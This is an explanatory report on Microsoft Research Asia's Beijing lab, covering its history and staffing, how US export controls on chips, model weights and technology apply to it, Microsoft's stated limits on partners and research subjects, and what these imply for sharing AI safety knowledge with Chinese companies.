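# Microsoft Research Asia under US export controls, and what it shows about AI safety exchange with China

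## What the Beijing lab is and why it is disputed

Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) is a computer science laboratory that Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998. Microsoft owns it outright and runs it as part of Microsoft Research, its worldwide research division. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists subjects that range from computing fundamentals to "AI and society" and AI for industry and science. It also lists sites in Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong, besides the Beijing headquarters. Many people who now lead Chinese AI companies worked at the lab early in their careers. Since 2022 the lab has operated under US export controls on advanced chips, and politicians in Washington have asked why an American company still does AI research in Beijing.

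The lab is also a useful case for the narrower question of whether American and Chinese AI companies could share what they learn about making AI safe without breaking the law or provoking their governments. Few American companies besides Microsoft have moved technical knowledge between the two countries for so long or under so much scrutiny.

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, picked Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born specialist in speech recognition, to build the lab. When Microsoft (1998) announced the lab on 4 November 1998, it had five employees. Microsoft planned to employ 100 people there within a few years and expected to spend about $80 million over six years. In an article the same week, Microsoft (1998) wrote that the lab would begin operating in January 1999 and would do long-term research, mainly on speech and other ways of making computers easier to use. The lab was called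 Microsoft Research, China, until it took its present name in 2001.

Chinese officials attended the announcement, and the minister for the information industry, Wu Jichuan, endorsed the project. Microsoft promised to cooperate closely with the authorities, universities and research institutes in China, and said that the lab would help the country to build "a strong IT industry". Microsoft presented this as a benefit in 1998, but American critics now cite much the same idea as an objection to the lab.

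The lab's researchers appear to publish most of their work, much as a university department would, though nobody outside Microsoft can count what the company held back. In the lab's twentieth year, Microsoft took pride in its scores of academic papers and was still repeating MIT Technology Review's 2004 description of it as the world's hottest computer lab. Some of the research went into products. *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, a Microsoft company history, credits the lab with the technology behind Bing Pinyin, a tool for typing Chinese on a computer, and with the core technology of Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China and then adapted for other countries.

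### The lab, the engineers and the Shanghai centre

The lab is easy to confuse with Microsoft's engineering workforce in China, which is many times larger, or with a centre in Shanghai that Microsoft closed in early 2025. Readers who confuse them mistake news about product engineers or customer support for news about AI research.

Most of Microsoft's technical staff in China build products. They belong to the Asia-Pacific Research and Development Group, which Microsoft incorporated in 2006. Microsoft's *Teams* lists MSRA as one of six units in the group. The other five work on office software and Windows, consumer AI, cloud services, hardware such as Surface accessories, and partnerships with outside firms. Asia Financial, citing a Wall Street Journal report of May 2024, said the group had about 7,000 engineers, most of them in China. *HR Business Partner*, a Microsoft job advert from around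 the same time, gave a figure of over 7,000. Microsoft's *Introduction* to the group gave "over 6,000 scientists and engineers" in a version online in late 2024, and a newer version gives no number. The gap may reflect different dates or loose rounding. On any of these figures, the lab's researchers are a few per cent of the group.

The lab and the group overlap in their leadership. Lidong Zhou is the lab's managing director, and Microsoft's *Leadership team* also listed him as the group's chief scientist. The group has a separate chairman, Qi Zhang, whom Microsoft appointed on 28 September 2026 to succeed Yongdong Wang, who retired. The notice on the Chinese portal Sina, *微软公司任命张祺博士为微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026), describes Zhang's career in search advertising, Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which gives a fair idea of what the larger group does.

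For *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China*, Chen visited Microsoft's IoT & AI Insider Lab in Shanghai's Zhangjiang technology zone and found it dark, with the logo gone and the equipment cleared out. (IoT is the "internet of things", meaning machines and sensors that send data over a network.) Workers nearby said it had shut in January or February 2025. Microsoft did not immediately comment. A photo caption in the article calls it a "research lab", so a reader could well conclude that Microsoft had closed part of MSRA.

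The Shanghai lab that Microsoft closed was the Insider Lab, which opened in May 2019 and helped other companies put connected devices and AI into their products. Global Times reported at the opening that it would serve manufacturing, retail, medicine, finance and urban construction. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Shutters Shanghai Lab In Latest China Pullback* cited figures from the technology zone showing that the lab had supported 258 projects involving nearly 100 companies by its fifth anniversary. Microsoft ran similar centres in cities such as Munich, Kobe and Milwaukee. MSRA has a separate Shanghai site in a different district, which Microsoft announced eight months before the Insider Lab opened (Qian, 2018, *Microsoft to Build AI Lab in Shanghai*). Microsoft still lists that site's address.

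Another closure followed within weeks. Reuters, citing the Chinese outlet Caijing, reported that Wicresoft, a Microsoft joint venture, would end its operations in China and lay off about 2,000 people (*Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*). Wicresoft's staff handled after-sales support. These events are decent evidence that Microsoft is shrinking its business in China, but weak evidence about the lab.

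### How many people work there

Published headcounts for the lab range from about 200 to 800, mostly because they cover different groups of people. *Microsoft Research*, an undated reference page, gives "more than 300 researchers and developers". Whether a count includes developers matters because the lab has not employed only researchers. Microsoft set up an Advanced Technology Center inside MSRA to turn research into products, and planned to staff it with 80 engineers and developers in its first year (Microsoft, 2003).

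The lower staff figure excludes engineers. By the late 2010s the Beijing site employed more than 200 scientists and also involved over 300 visiting scholars and students, according to a BBC report reprinted in VietNamNet's *Blocking research with China would hurt, Microsoft boss says*. These visitors are separate from the figure of about 300 staff. In January 2024 the New York Times described a "200-person" lab in an article that survives as tech4sn's copy, *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024). The staff figures of 300 and 200 don't show that the lab shrank, because the larger one includes developers and has no date.

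The figure of 800 is harder to explain because it is far above any of these staff counts. The nearest match is the Wall Street Journal's report that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 employees in China to consider moving abroad. Those employees worked on machine learning and cloud computing, so some may have belonged to the lab, but Microsoft made the offer across a much larger workforce. Without a source that explains it, the figure should not be used as the size of the lab.

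The best estimate is therefore about 200 research staff as of early 2024, plus a changing number of students and visitors who may at times have outnumbered them. There is no good figure for late 2026. Some researchers have since moved or left, and Microsoft's description of the lab no longer includes a headcount.

### The argument over the lab

Microsoft's main argument for keeping the lab is access to talent. Gates described it as a way to reach China's "deep pool of intellectual talent", and the company's research leaders credit it with important technical breakthroughs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also told the BBC that much AI research happens in public anyway, and that putting up barriers might "hurt more" than it helped. Brad Smith, the company's president, supports engagement with what he calls guardrails, which are Microsoft's own limits on what the Beijing lab may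 study.

Opponents worry about where the lab's knowledge ends up. The New York Times article describes two risks that its sources called hypothetical. China could hack or infiltrate the lab, or researchers could leave for Chinese companies that work closely with the state. The second risk is less hypothetical, because researchers have already left for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and some helped to found Megvii, whose facial recognition systems contributed to state surveillance in China. It is unclear how much those companies gained from the lab that they could not have got from published papers or from another employer.

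*Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, a 2025 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, concludes that Microsoft's long presence in China helped the Chinese Communist Party. It notes that several leading engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose model startled the American industry in January 2025, had trained at Microsoft's lab. Senator Josh Hawley had already told Microsoft to shut the lab down in a post of 11 January 2024, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*. He also said that no American company should partner with China on AI "in any way".

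Hawley's position would rule out safety work along with everything else. Closing the lab could also work against his own aim, because it would put the remaining researchers on the Chinese job market all at once. The narrower worry, that a lab in Beijing might pass on particular systems or methods with military uses, is easier to act on. Export controls and company limits are both meant to prevent this.

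### Company-level AI safety exchange

Company-level AI safety exchange means US and Chinese AI developers sharing safety knowledge directly with each other. They might share a method for testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon, details of a flaw that lets users get round a model's safeguards, or a report of an AI system doing something its developer had not authorised. The definition excludes talks between governments and ordinary publication. A company that posts a paper for anyone to read has not dealt directly with a Chinese counterpart, although publication may turn out to be the easiest substitute.

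Microsoft has had to answer legal, security and political questions about its Beijing lab for years, because US export law can apply to a transfer of technology to China even when the sender and the recipient work for the same company. An American AI developer would face similar questions if it discovered a way to strip the safeguards from its own model and wanted to warn a Chinese rival whose model it suspected had the same weakness. Its lawyers would ask whether the warning counted as an export of controlled technology, its security staff would ask whether it revealed too much, and its public affairs office would ask how it would look to a Senate committee.

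The Beijing lab is a limited guide to safety exchange with Chinese companies. Microsoft can give its Beijing staff access to a system and later withdraw it, bind them to secrecy and dismiss them if they break the rules. Exchange with DeepSeek or Alibaba is harder than anything the lab does, because Microsoft competes with those companies and has no such control over their engineers. But a working AI lab needs a steady supply of code, computing power and access to advanced models, while a useful safety warning might fit on a page and reveal very little about how to build a better system. A rule that keeps Beijing researchers from using a new model therefore does not settle whether Microsoft could lawfully warn a Chinese developer about a flaw in it. The freedom to publish papers from Beijing also does not mean that Microsoft could send an unpublished test to a competitor.

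### Reading the evidence, and a chronology

Much of what is publicly known about the lab since 2022 comes either from Microsoft, which has to reassure two governments at once, or from current and former staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, and these accounts sometimes conflict. In January 2024 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said there had been "no discussion or advocacy" about closing the lab, while four unnamed people told the New York Times that the idea had come up. Two more unnamed people told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closure and decided to relocate some of its top researchers instead (*Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, August 2026). Lee spoke on the record but had a reason to deny that closure was discussed. The staff accounts support each other, but outsiders cannot check who the speakers were or how much they saw.

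News reports are also hard to weigh because a dozen articles can rest on one set of interviews. The Abacus' *Microsoft won't shut down the Beijing AI Lab* draws largely on the New York Times article. TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023) summarises the Financial Times, and Semafor's account of the relocation offer draws on the Wall Street Journal. Other kinds of evidence have gaps too. A regulation sets out what Microsoft may do, which can be much more than it chooses to do. Research papers cover only the work the company released. A career history can show that an engineer worked at the lab in a given year, but not what the engineer learned there. A claim is stronger when two of these kinds of evidence, gathered independently, support it.

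The main dates are these:

- November 1998: Microsoft announces the lab in Beijing, with Kai-Fu Lee in charge.
- 2001: The lab becomes Microsoft Research Asia, according to Microsoft.
- January 2006: Microsoft incorporates its Asia-Pacific Research and Development Group.
- September 2018: Microsoft announces an MSRA site in Shanghai.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
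- June 2023: The Financial Times reports that Microsoft is moving some leading researchers from Beijing to a new lab in Vancouver.
- January 2024: The New York Times reports a debate inside Microsoft over the lab's future, and Hawley calls for its closure.
- May 2024: The Wall Street Journal reports the relocation offer to 700 to 800 employees in China.
- Early 2025: Microsoft closes the IoT & AI Insider Lab in Shanghai.
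- August and September 2026: Reuters reports that Microsoft once considered closing the Beijing lab; Qi Zhang becomes chairman of the research and development group.

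## What US export law lets Microsoft share with its own lab

US law lets Microsoft share anything already public with its Beijing lab, and probably most ordinary AI software. The company needs a government licence to send the lab an advanced AI chip or unpublished know-how for making one. These rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

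Before sharing an item, a company must determine whether it is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood on 7 April 2026, applies that term to everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere, with some exclusions. The company then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code (advanced AI chips are in 3A090). An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and seldom needs a licence for China unless the recipient or intended use is a problem.

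### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, last updated in January 2025, defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner". Emailing a file from Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, to Beijing is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop. If Microsoft gives a Beijing employee a password that it knows will allow access to controlled technology stored in Redmond, it needs the same permission as it would to send the technology.

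The definition has no exception for a recipient that the sender owns. Ownership matters only where a particular rule makes it relevant. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, introduced a chip licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and exempted companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if they meet reporting conditions. It gave no such exemption for China. BIS would not have needed to write the exemption if common ownership alone removed the licence requirement.

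An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. If Microsoft releases controlled technology or source code to a Chinese national in Redmond, BIS treats the release as a "deemed export" to China. "Technology" here means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version a computer runs. Releasing object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, although sending it to Beijing is still an ordinary export. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from an American research laboratory, lists letting someone read plans, conversation and hands-on training as forms of release.

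Under the rule, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The deemed-export rule does not apply to US permanent residents, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains, or to some people with protected status under immigration law.

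In Vancouver the equivalent is a deemed reexport, which BIS defines as a release of technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another. The same rule would apply in Beijing if the lab showed controlled source code to a Japanese researcher. But BIS does not count showing code to a Chinese national in Vancouver as a deemed reexport if Microsoft could send that code to China without a licence.

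Even if a technology would normally need a licence, the Vancouver lab may be able to share it with a permanent employee. The BIS text of April 2026 requires the lab to be authorised to hold the technology and to have effective procedures against diversion, meaning onward transfer to a forbidden place or use. The lab must also meet one of several other conditions. The most widely available one involves a confidentiality agreement and screening for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone, but regular travel to China, a home there or continuing business ties all count as substantive contacts, and BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk. Someone who had recently moved from the Beijing lab might well have them. A summer intern would not qualify, because the job has to last at least a year.

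### Advanced chips and the knowledge behind them

BIS first imposed the current kind of chip controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It tightened them with rules released on 17 October 2023. One of these, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), simplified the performance tests in entry 3A090 and added paragraphs to nine other entries to identify products that reach the same performance, so an exporter can't avoid the control by putting the chip inside a server. BIS changed the controls again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), and in January 2025 it wrote a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced.

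Factories outside the United States make many of these chips, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made products when they depend on specified American technology, software or equipment. Buying a restricted chip from an Asian supplier would not let Microsoft avoid the rule.

The largest loosening came on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants no longer have to overcome a default of refusal, but they still need a licence.

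*§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the government's online eCFR (current to 8 June 2026), sets the precise limits. A chip going to a user in China qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter supplies extra information. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. All other applications for China face a presumption of denial.

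The softer policy covers exports of "commodities", which means hardware. Read literally, it excludes the technology for making that hardware, so Microsoft would have a better chance of getting permission to send an H200 to Beijing than to send the unpublished design documents for one.

American ownership does not help with either application. The review policy depends on whether the user is in China, and has no separate track for users headquartered in the US. The June text included a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in certain favoured countries, but gave the China policy precedence when an application met the criteria for both. For high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, BIS does presume approval for a user in China if neither the user nor its ultimate parent is headquartered there. This is of limited use to a research lab, which needs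 complete machines.

BIS revised parts of § 742.6 in November 2026. The January 2026 review policy for chips going to China probably still stands, because two law-firm summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), list no change to that policy.

The rules on chip technology are looser for people outside China. Under the June text, the licence requirements for advanced chips and related technology do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports. Microsoft could therefore show an advanced chip design to a Chinese engineer in Redmond or Vancouver without the licence it would need to email the same file to Beijing. If the engineer then took the file to China, that would be an ordinary export.

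The exemption covers only those licence requirements, so the separate rules about dangerous recipients and uses still apply. For some quantum technology and for the technology behind gate-all-around transistors, a newer way of building chips, the general exemption excludes people whose latest citizenship or permanent residency is Chinese. BIS made a partial allowance for staff a company already employed on 6 September 2024, and a separate general licence covers gate-all-around technology for Chinese nationals.

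The law therefore gives Microsoft a reason to move researchers out of China rather than send technology in. The relocations to Vancouver that the Financial Times reported in 2023 are consistent with that incentive, but they aren't evidence that export law was the motive.

### Closed model weights

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. BIS first controlled weights in January 2025, in a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers do not release the weights to the public.

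The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it left out open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The threshold for closed models would therefore have risen each time a developer released a stronger open model. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights abroad under a licence exception, but not to a country under an arms embargo, so Microsoft could have used it to send weights to a lab in an allied country but not to its lab in Beijing.

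The legal status of this control was confusing for most of the time it existed. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and its main compliance date was 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule. It also told its enforcement staff not to apply it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes. The announcement could not repeal the rule, however, so the rule remained in the regulations.

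A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered whether Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), dated 12 May 2026, GAO found that the policy was a rule that required submission. It also treated the AI Diffusion Rule as legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it, though that was not the question it had to decide. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their exports against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. It also noted that companies could argue they had relied on the BIS announcement.

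BIS removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, and the control list has had no entry specifically for model weights since. For about eighteen months before that, it was unlawful to send the weights of a top closed model to Beijing without a licence, but BIS officials had instructions not to enforce the rule. The five-year period still applies to anything a company sent while the rule was in force.

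The EAR may still cover weights after the repeal. BIS had classed them as technology, as the E in 4E091 indicates. Without that entry, a lawyer has to ask whether a file of learned numbers counts as technology, as software, or as information that the EAR do not cover. If weights are subject to the EAR but not on the list, they are EAR99, and Microsoft would need a licence only if the recipient or the intended use required one. Microsoft's own limits on the lab's access to advanced models are stricter than these rules.

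### Using chips outside China

For training a model, a researcher in Beijing can rent time on chips in another country, which can work just as well as having them in the building. BIS had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and describes the November rule as a significant exception to it.

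The new § 744.24 requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A cluster of about 570 chips, each just under the 21,000 TPP limit for case-by-case review, would reach the threshold. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such companies. Linked data centres count together, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid the threshold. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

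Data centres that were already serving these customers at that scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS is still collecting comments and could change the details.

BIS probably did not have Microsoft's lab in mind, since the lab's ultimate parent is in Redmond. But the lab is headquartered in Beijing, and BIS wrote the test as headquarters "or" ultimate parent, so a Chinese subsidiary of an American company could meet it on a literal reading. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get round the chip controls, and a lab controlled by Microsoft is not such a company. A reading based on that purpose would exclude the lab and seems more likely to be right, though it is a weak basis for a large investment.

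The answer matters because BIS reads "for" broadly. Holland & Knight report that the word includes a data centre customer from outside China who trains AI models for a company the test covers, or provides models to one. If the test covered the Beijing lab, Microsoft could face questions about its use of chips in, say, Singapore to build a model for the lab.

Section 744.24 does not seem to cover researchers in Beijing who remotely use chips in Microsoft's American data centres. The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and none of these has happened to a chip that has never left the United States. If a researcher in Beijing downloaded controlled technology while using those chips, that would still be an export.

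BIS also claims that part of this restriction dates from October 2023, when it began requiring licences for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says this phrase always covered a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a foreign data centre, and has advised companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a surprise announcement that the ban had been there all along. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The critics have the stronger case on the history, because a published BIS statement had suggested the opposite to companies. No court has tested BIS's view, so companies can't safely ignore it.

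### Public information and research

The most useful exclusion for a research lab covers published information. Under § 734.7, technology and software are outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". They can be published on a website open to everyone, in a public library or at an open conference. The exclusion does not cover classified material, computer files that can produce gun parts, or certain encryption software.

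The exclusion also covers material that has not yet been published. A Redmond researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a co-author in Beijing if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. This would cover much of what academic collaborators ordinarily send each other, but not a confidential report that the company never meant to publish.

A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, which BIS defines as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Both universities and corporate labs can use it. The researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If Microsoft decides to keep a result to itself, that result becomes subject to the EAR.

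The exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. For example, if Microsoft gives the Beijing lab confidential software to use in an experiment, the software remains subject to the EAR even when the lab plans to publish the findings.

Company review before publication can also affect whether export law covers research. BIS accepts a short delay to protect patent rights, and a check by a research sponsor that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information. It does not mention a review in which managers may block a paper because its subject is politically sensitive. Work awaiting that kind of approval may be subject to the EAR until the company clears it. An internal rule that Microsoft adopted out of caution could therefore bring more of the lab's unpublished work under export law.

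### Recipients and uses

An item that is not on the control list can still need a licence, depending on who receives it. The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS often refuses these licences, and the terms vary by organisation. BIS also restricts exports of certain items to military users in China, some of which it names on a Military End-User List.

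For the Beijing lab, these lists matter most for visitors and outside partners. A visiting student may still belong to a university on the Entity List while working at Microsoft. If the lab gave the student unpublished code, Microsoft would have to decide whether the recipient was the student or the university. The safest course would be to share only published material or to check the university's entry first. Sharing with a separate Chinese company requires the same checks, but Microsoft lacks the control over that company's staff that it has over its own.

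Other rules apply to people rather than items. BIS restricts certain activities by "US persons", wherever they are, related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles and some kinds of military intelligence work. An American manager in Beijing could break these rules by helping with a forbidden project even if everything the project used was Chinese. Ordinary research on language or vision has little to do with such projects, but the manager would need to know who was using the results and for what. The Treasury Department has separate rules on American investment in Chinese AI.

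### Four items and two places

Suppose that in December 2026 Microsoft sends four items from Redmond to the Beijing lab, and then makes each available to an employee at the lab's Vancouver site. The employee is a Chinese citizen who has a permanent job there but is not yet a permanent resident of Canada. None of the recipients is on a BIS list, and none of the work is military.

| Item | Redmond to Beijing | Chinese citizen in Vancouver |
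|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Unpublished training code | An export, but probably no licence needed | Probably no licence needed |
| Closed model weights | Probably no licence needed since 19 November 2026 | Probably no licence needed |
| Restricted AI chip | Licence needed; BIS reviews weaker chips case by case and presumes denial for stronger ones | No licence needed just to let the employee use a chip in Canada |

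The benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, is easy to assess if all of it is public. Developers sometimes publish the questions but keep the answers secret so that nobody can train a model to pass. Those answers are not published information, so Microsoft would have to assess them separately.

Training code is harder to classify because the term can mean many things. A program that feeds text to a model and adjusts its weights is probably EAR99. The control list also covers software for advanced chips and servers, mainly for designing or making them. Code that only runs on a chip should fall outside those entries, but a package that combined it with chip design tools might not. Encryption features could bring the code under other entries. If the code is part of research that the team is free to publish, it may not be subject to the EAR at all. If the code would need a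 licence for China, the Vancouver lab would have to rely on the screening rules for permanent employees or apply for a licence.

Whether Microsoft could legally share the weights depends heavily on the date. If Microsoft had sent the same file to Beijing in June 2026, and the model had been powerful enough to be covered, the company would have broken a rule that BIS was not enforcing. Sharing the weights with the Vancouver employee would have been easier even then, because the 2025 control exempted deemed exports and reexports to permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

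The deemed-reexport rule does not apply when someone merely uses a chip, because a chip is a physical object. BIS also does not now require a chip licence for Canada. If Microsoft shipped the chip from Beijing to Vancouver, that would be a reexport to Canada, and Microsoft would have to check the conditions of the licence under which the chip entered China. If the employee also wanted the chip's unpublished design documents, the exemption for deemed reexports would probably cover them, unless they involved the newer transistor technology.

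If Canada granted the employee permanent residence, BIS would treat them as Canadian for releases of technology in Vancouver, even if they still held a Chinese passport. Microsoft would still face the same limits on what it could send to the employee's former colleagues in Beijing.

Microsoft can ask BIS for a formal classification of an item or an advisory opinion on a planned transfer. It would be sensible to ask about the training code and the weights, where the answer depends on technical details, and about whether a Beijing lab with an American parent is headquartered in China.

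## What Microsoft has said about its limits

Microsoft says its own limits on the Beijing lab are stricter than US export law. Brad Smith, the company's president, gave the fullest account of them when he answered questions from Congress in 2023 and 2024. He was fairly clear about which Chinese institutions the lab won't work with. The limits on what the lab may study are less clear, because Microsoft has described them differently almost every time.

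Lying to Congress can be a crime, so these written answers deserve more weight than a press release. They show what Microsoft was willing to commit to in front of politicians who doubted that the lab should exist. But Microsoft did not tell the Senate who checks that the lab obeys the limits, what happens to someone who breaks one, or whether managers can grant exceptions.

### The Senate hearing

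Smith testified under oath on 12 September 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The hearing was about regulating AI in general. Miller (2023) published a lightly edited record of it in *Transcript*. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether Microsoft was too entwined with China and named MSRA as an example.

Smith replied that the company had "very specific controls on who uses our technology and for what and how". As examples, he said Microsoft did not "do work on" quantum computing, "provide" facial recognition services or "focus on" synthetic media (pictures, sound or video that AI has generated or altered). He mentioned "a whole variety" of other things but did not name them.

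Smith's three verbs differ in what they rule out. A company that provides no facial recognition services can still research the subject, and one that doesn't focus on synthetic media may still do some work on it. Smith was speaking off the cuff and may not have intended these distinctions. But a few minutes later he told Hawley that Microsoft had "very tight controls that limit the use of facial recognition in China", and that these made real-time surveillance very difficult if not impossible. Those controls would seem unnecessary if Microsoft provided no facial recognition there.

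Hawley also raised MS Celeb, a database of faces that Microsoft released in 2016 and took down three years later. He said China had used it to train facial recognition systems. Smith said he was not familiar with that and would look into it. In written answers for the committee, Microsoft said it could not tell how many of the database's users were in China because it had no data on their locations. A ban on facial recognition work in Beijing would not have kept the database from users in China, because Microsoft had put it on the public internet.

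When Hawley asked whether Microsoft would close its centres in Beijing and Shanghai, Smith said he didn't think that would accomplish what the senator wanted. He accepted Hawley's figure of 10,000 employees in China, which includes far more people than the lab employs. He denied that Microsoft recruited them from state-owned businesses and then sent them back.

In another exchange, Hawley asked whether a Microsoft engineer in China could see what an American child had typed into the Bing chatbot, and Smith said he didn't believe so. Microsoft's written answer was much less reassuring. The company said that engineers outside the United States had no standing access to chat data linked to people's names, but that they could obtain chat data without the account details when an engineering task required it.

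### Limits on partners

The written answers are also more precise about the lab. Microsoft wrote that its AI work in China was subject to controls that "go beyond" what export controls and other laws required, and it gave these examples from MSRA:

- The lab does no joint research with staff or students of Chinese military institutes, and does not give them internships, fellowships or research grants.
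- It does not partner with academics in China who work for a university on the Entity List or the Unverified List.
- It does not undertake "any such collaborations" in China on sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition or synthetic media.

The Unverified List is milder than the Entity List. BIS lists a foreign organisation when it can't confirm that the organisation is a legitimate and reliable recipient, often because US officials could not complete an inspection. Companies may still export to a listed organisation, but they can't use licence exceptions, and they must get a signed statement from it before sending items that need no licence.

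These limits go beyond the law. A Beijing researcher could lawfully write a paper with a professor at an Entity List university if the two intended to publish their results and exchanged nothing that needed a licence. Microsoft says the lab won't do that. The lab also refuses to work with academics whose university's only fault may be a missed inspection.

The second rule covers academics who work for a listed university, but not its students. A computer science student there could therefore have applied for an internship, unless Microsoft also counted the university as a military institute. In practice the lab seems to have been stricter. *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of a Chinese news report, describes a halt to recruitment from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the "Seven Sons of National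 Defence", a group of civilian universities with close ties to the arms industry. The report is outside evidence that Microsoft turned at least one limit into a hiring rule.

In its January 2024 statement, in the New York Times article that tech4sn copied, Microsoft said it would not hire or work with students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military. This was broader in one respect, since "affiliated" would cover the Seven Sons more clearly than "military institutes" does. The word also leaves more to Microsoft's judgement, because no single official list identifies the affiliated universities.

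Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou is a harder case. Trivium China (2025), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, noted that the university was not on the Entity List but hosted a national supercomputing centre that was. Under the wording Microsoft gave the Senate, MSRA could have worked with most of the university's professors. Trivium thought Microsoft might be quietly tightening its compliance with US sanctions in early 2025. One of its clues was the closure of the Shanghai "AI lab", but that was the Insider Lab for business customers, so its closure is weak evidence of any change at MSRA.

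None of the partner limits mentions Chinese companies. Microsoft may have separate rules for them or decide case by case. But nothing it told the Senate would prevent the lab from sharing a safety test with Alibaba or DeepSeek, as long as the test did not involve a sensitive subject.

### Limits on subjects

Microsoft left quantum computing out of its written answers, perhaps because the senators' question was about its investment in AI. It also wrote only about collaborations. "Such" collaborations could mean those with academics at listed universities, but the lab had already ruled those out, so Microsoft probably meant joint work with any academic in China. On that reading, the lab's own staff could still study facial recognition among themselves.

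In January 2024 Microsoft said that the lab had restrictions on work related to quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. "Work related to" is broader than "collaborations" and would include research that the lab does alone. But the restrictions may not be outright bans. For example, a researcher might need a manager's approval, or be allowed to study a subject but not build a product.

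Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China* (August 2026) gives the strictest version. According to its summary, Smith testified to lawmakers in 2023 that Microsoft doesn't conduct research on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies in China. The table applies each version to three hypothetical projects at the Beijing lab.

| Project | Smith's testimony, September 2023 | Written answers | Microsoft's statement, January 2024 | Reuters, August 2026 |
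|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff study quantum computing on their own | Not allowed | Not mentioned | Restricted, perhaps not banned | Not allowed |
| Staff study facial recognition on their own | Allowed if it is not a service | Allowed | Restricted, perhaps not banned | Probably not allowed |
| Staff and a Chinese university study synthetic media | Allowed if it is not a focus | Not allowed | Restricted, perhaps not banned | Probably not allowed |

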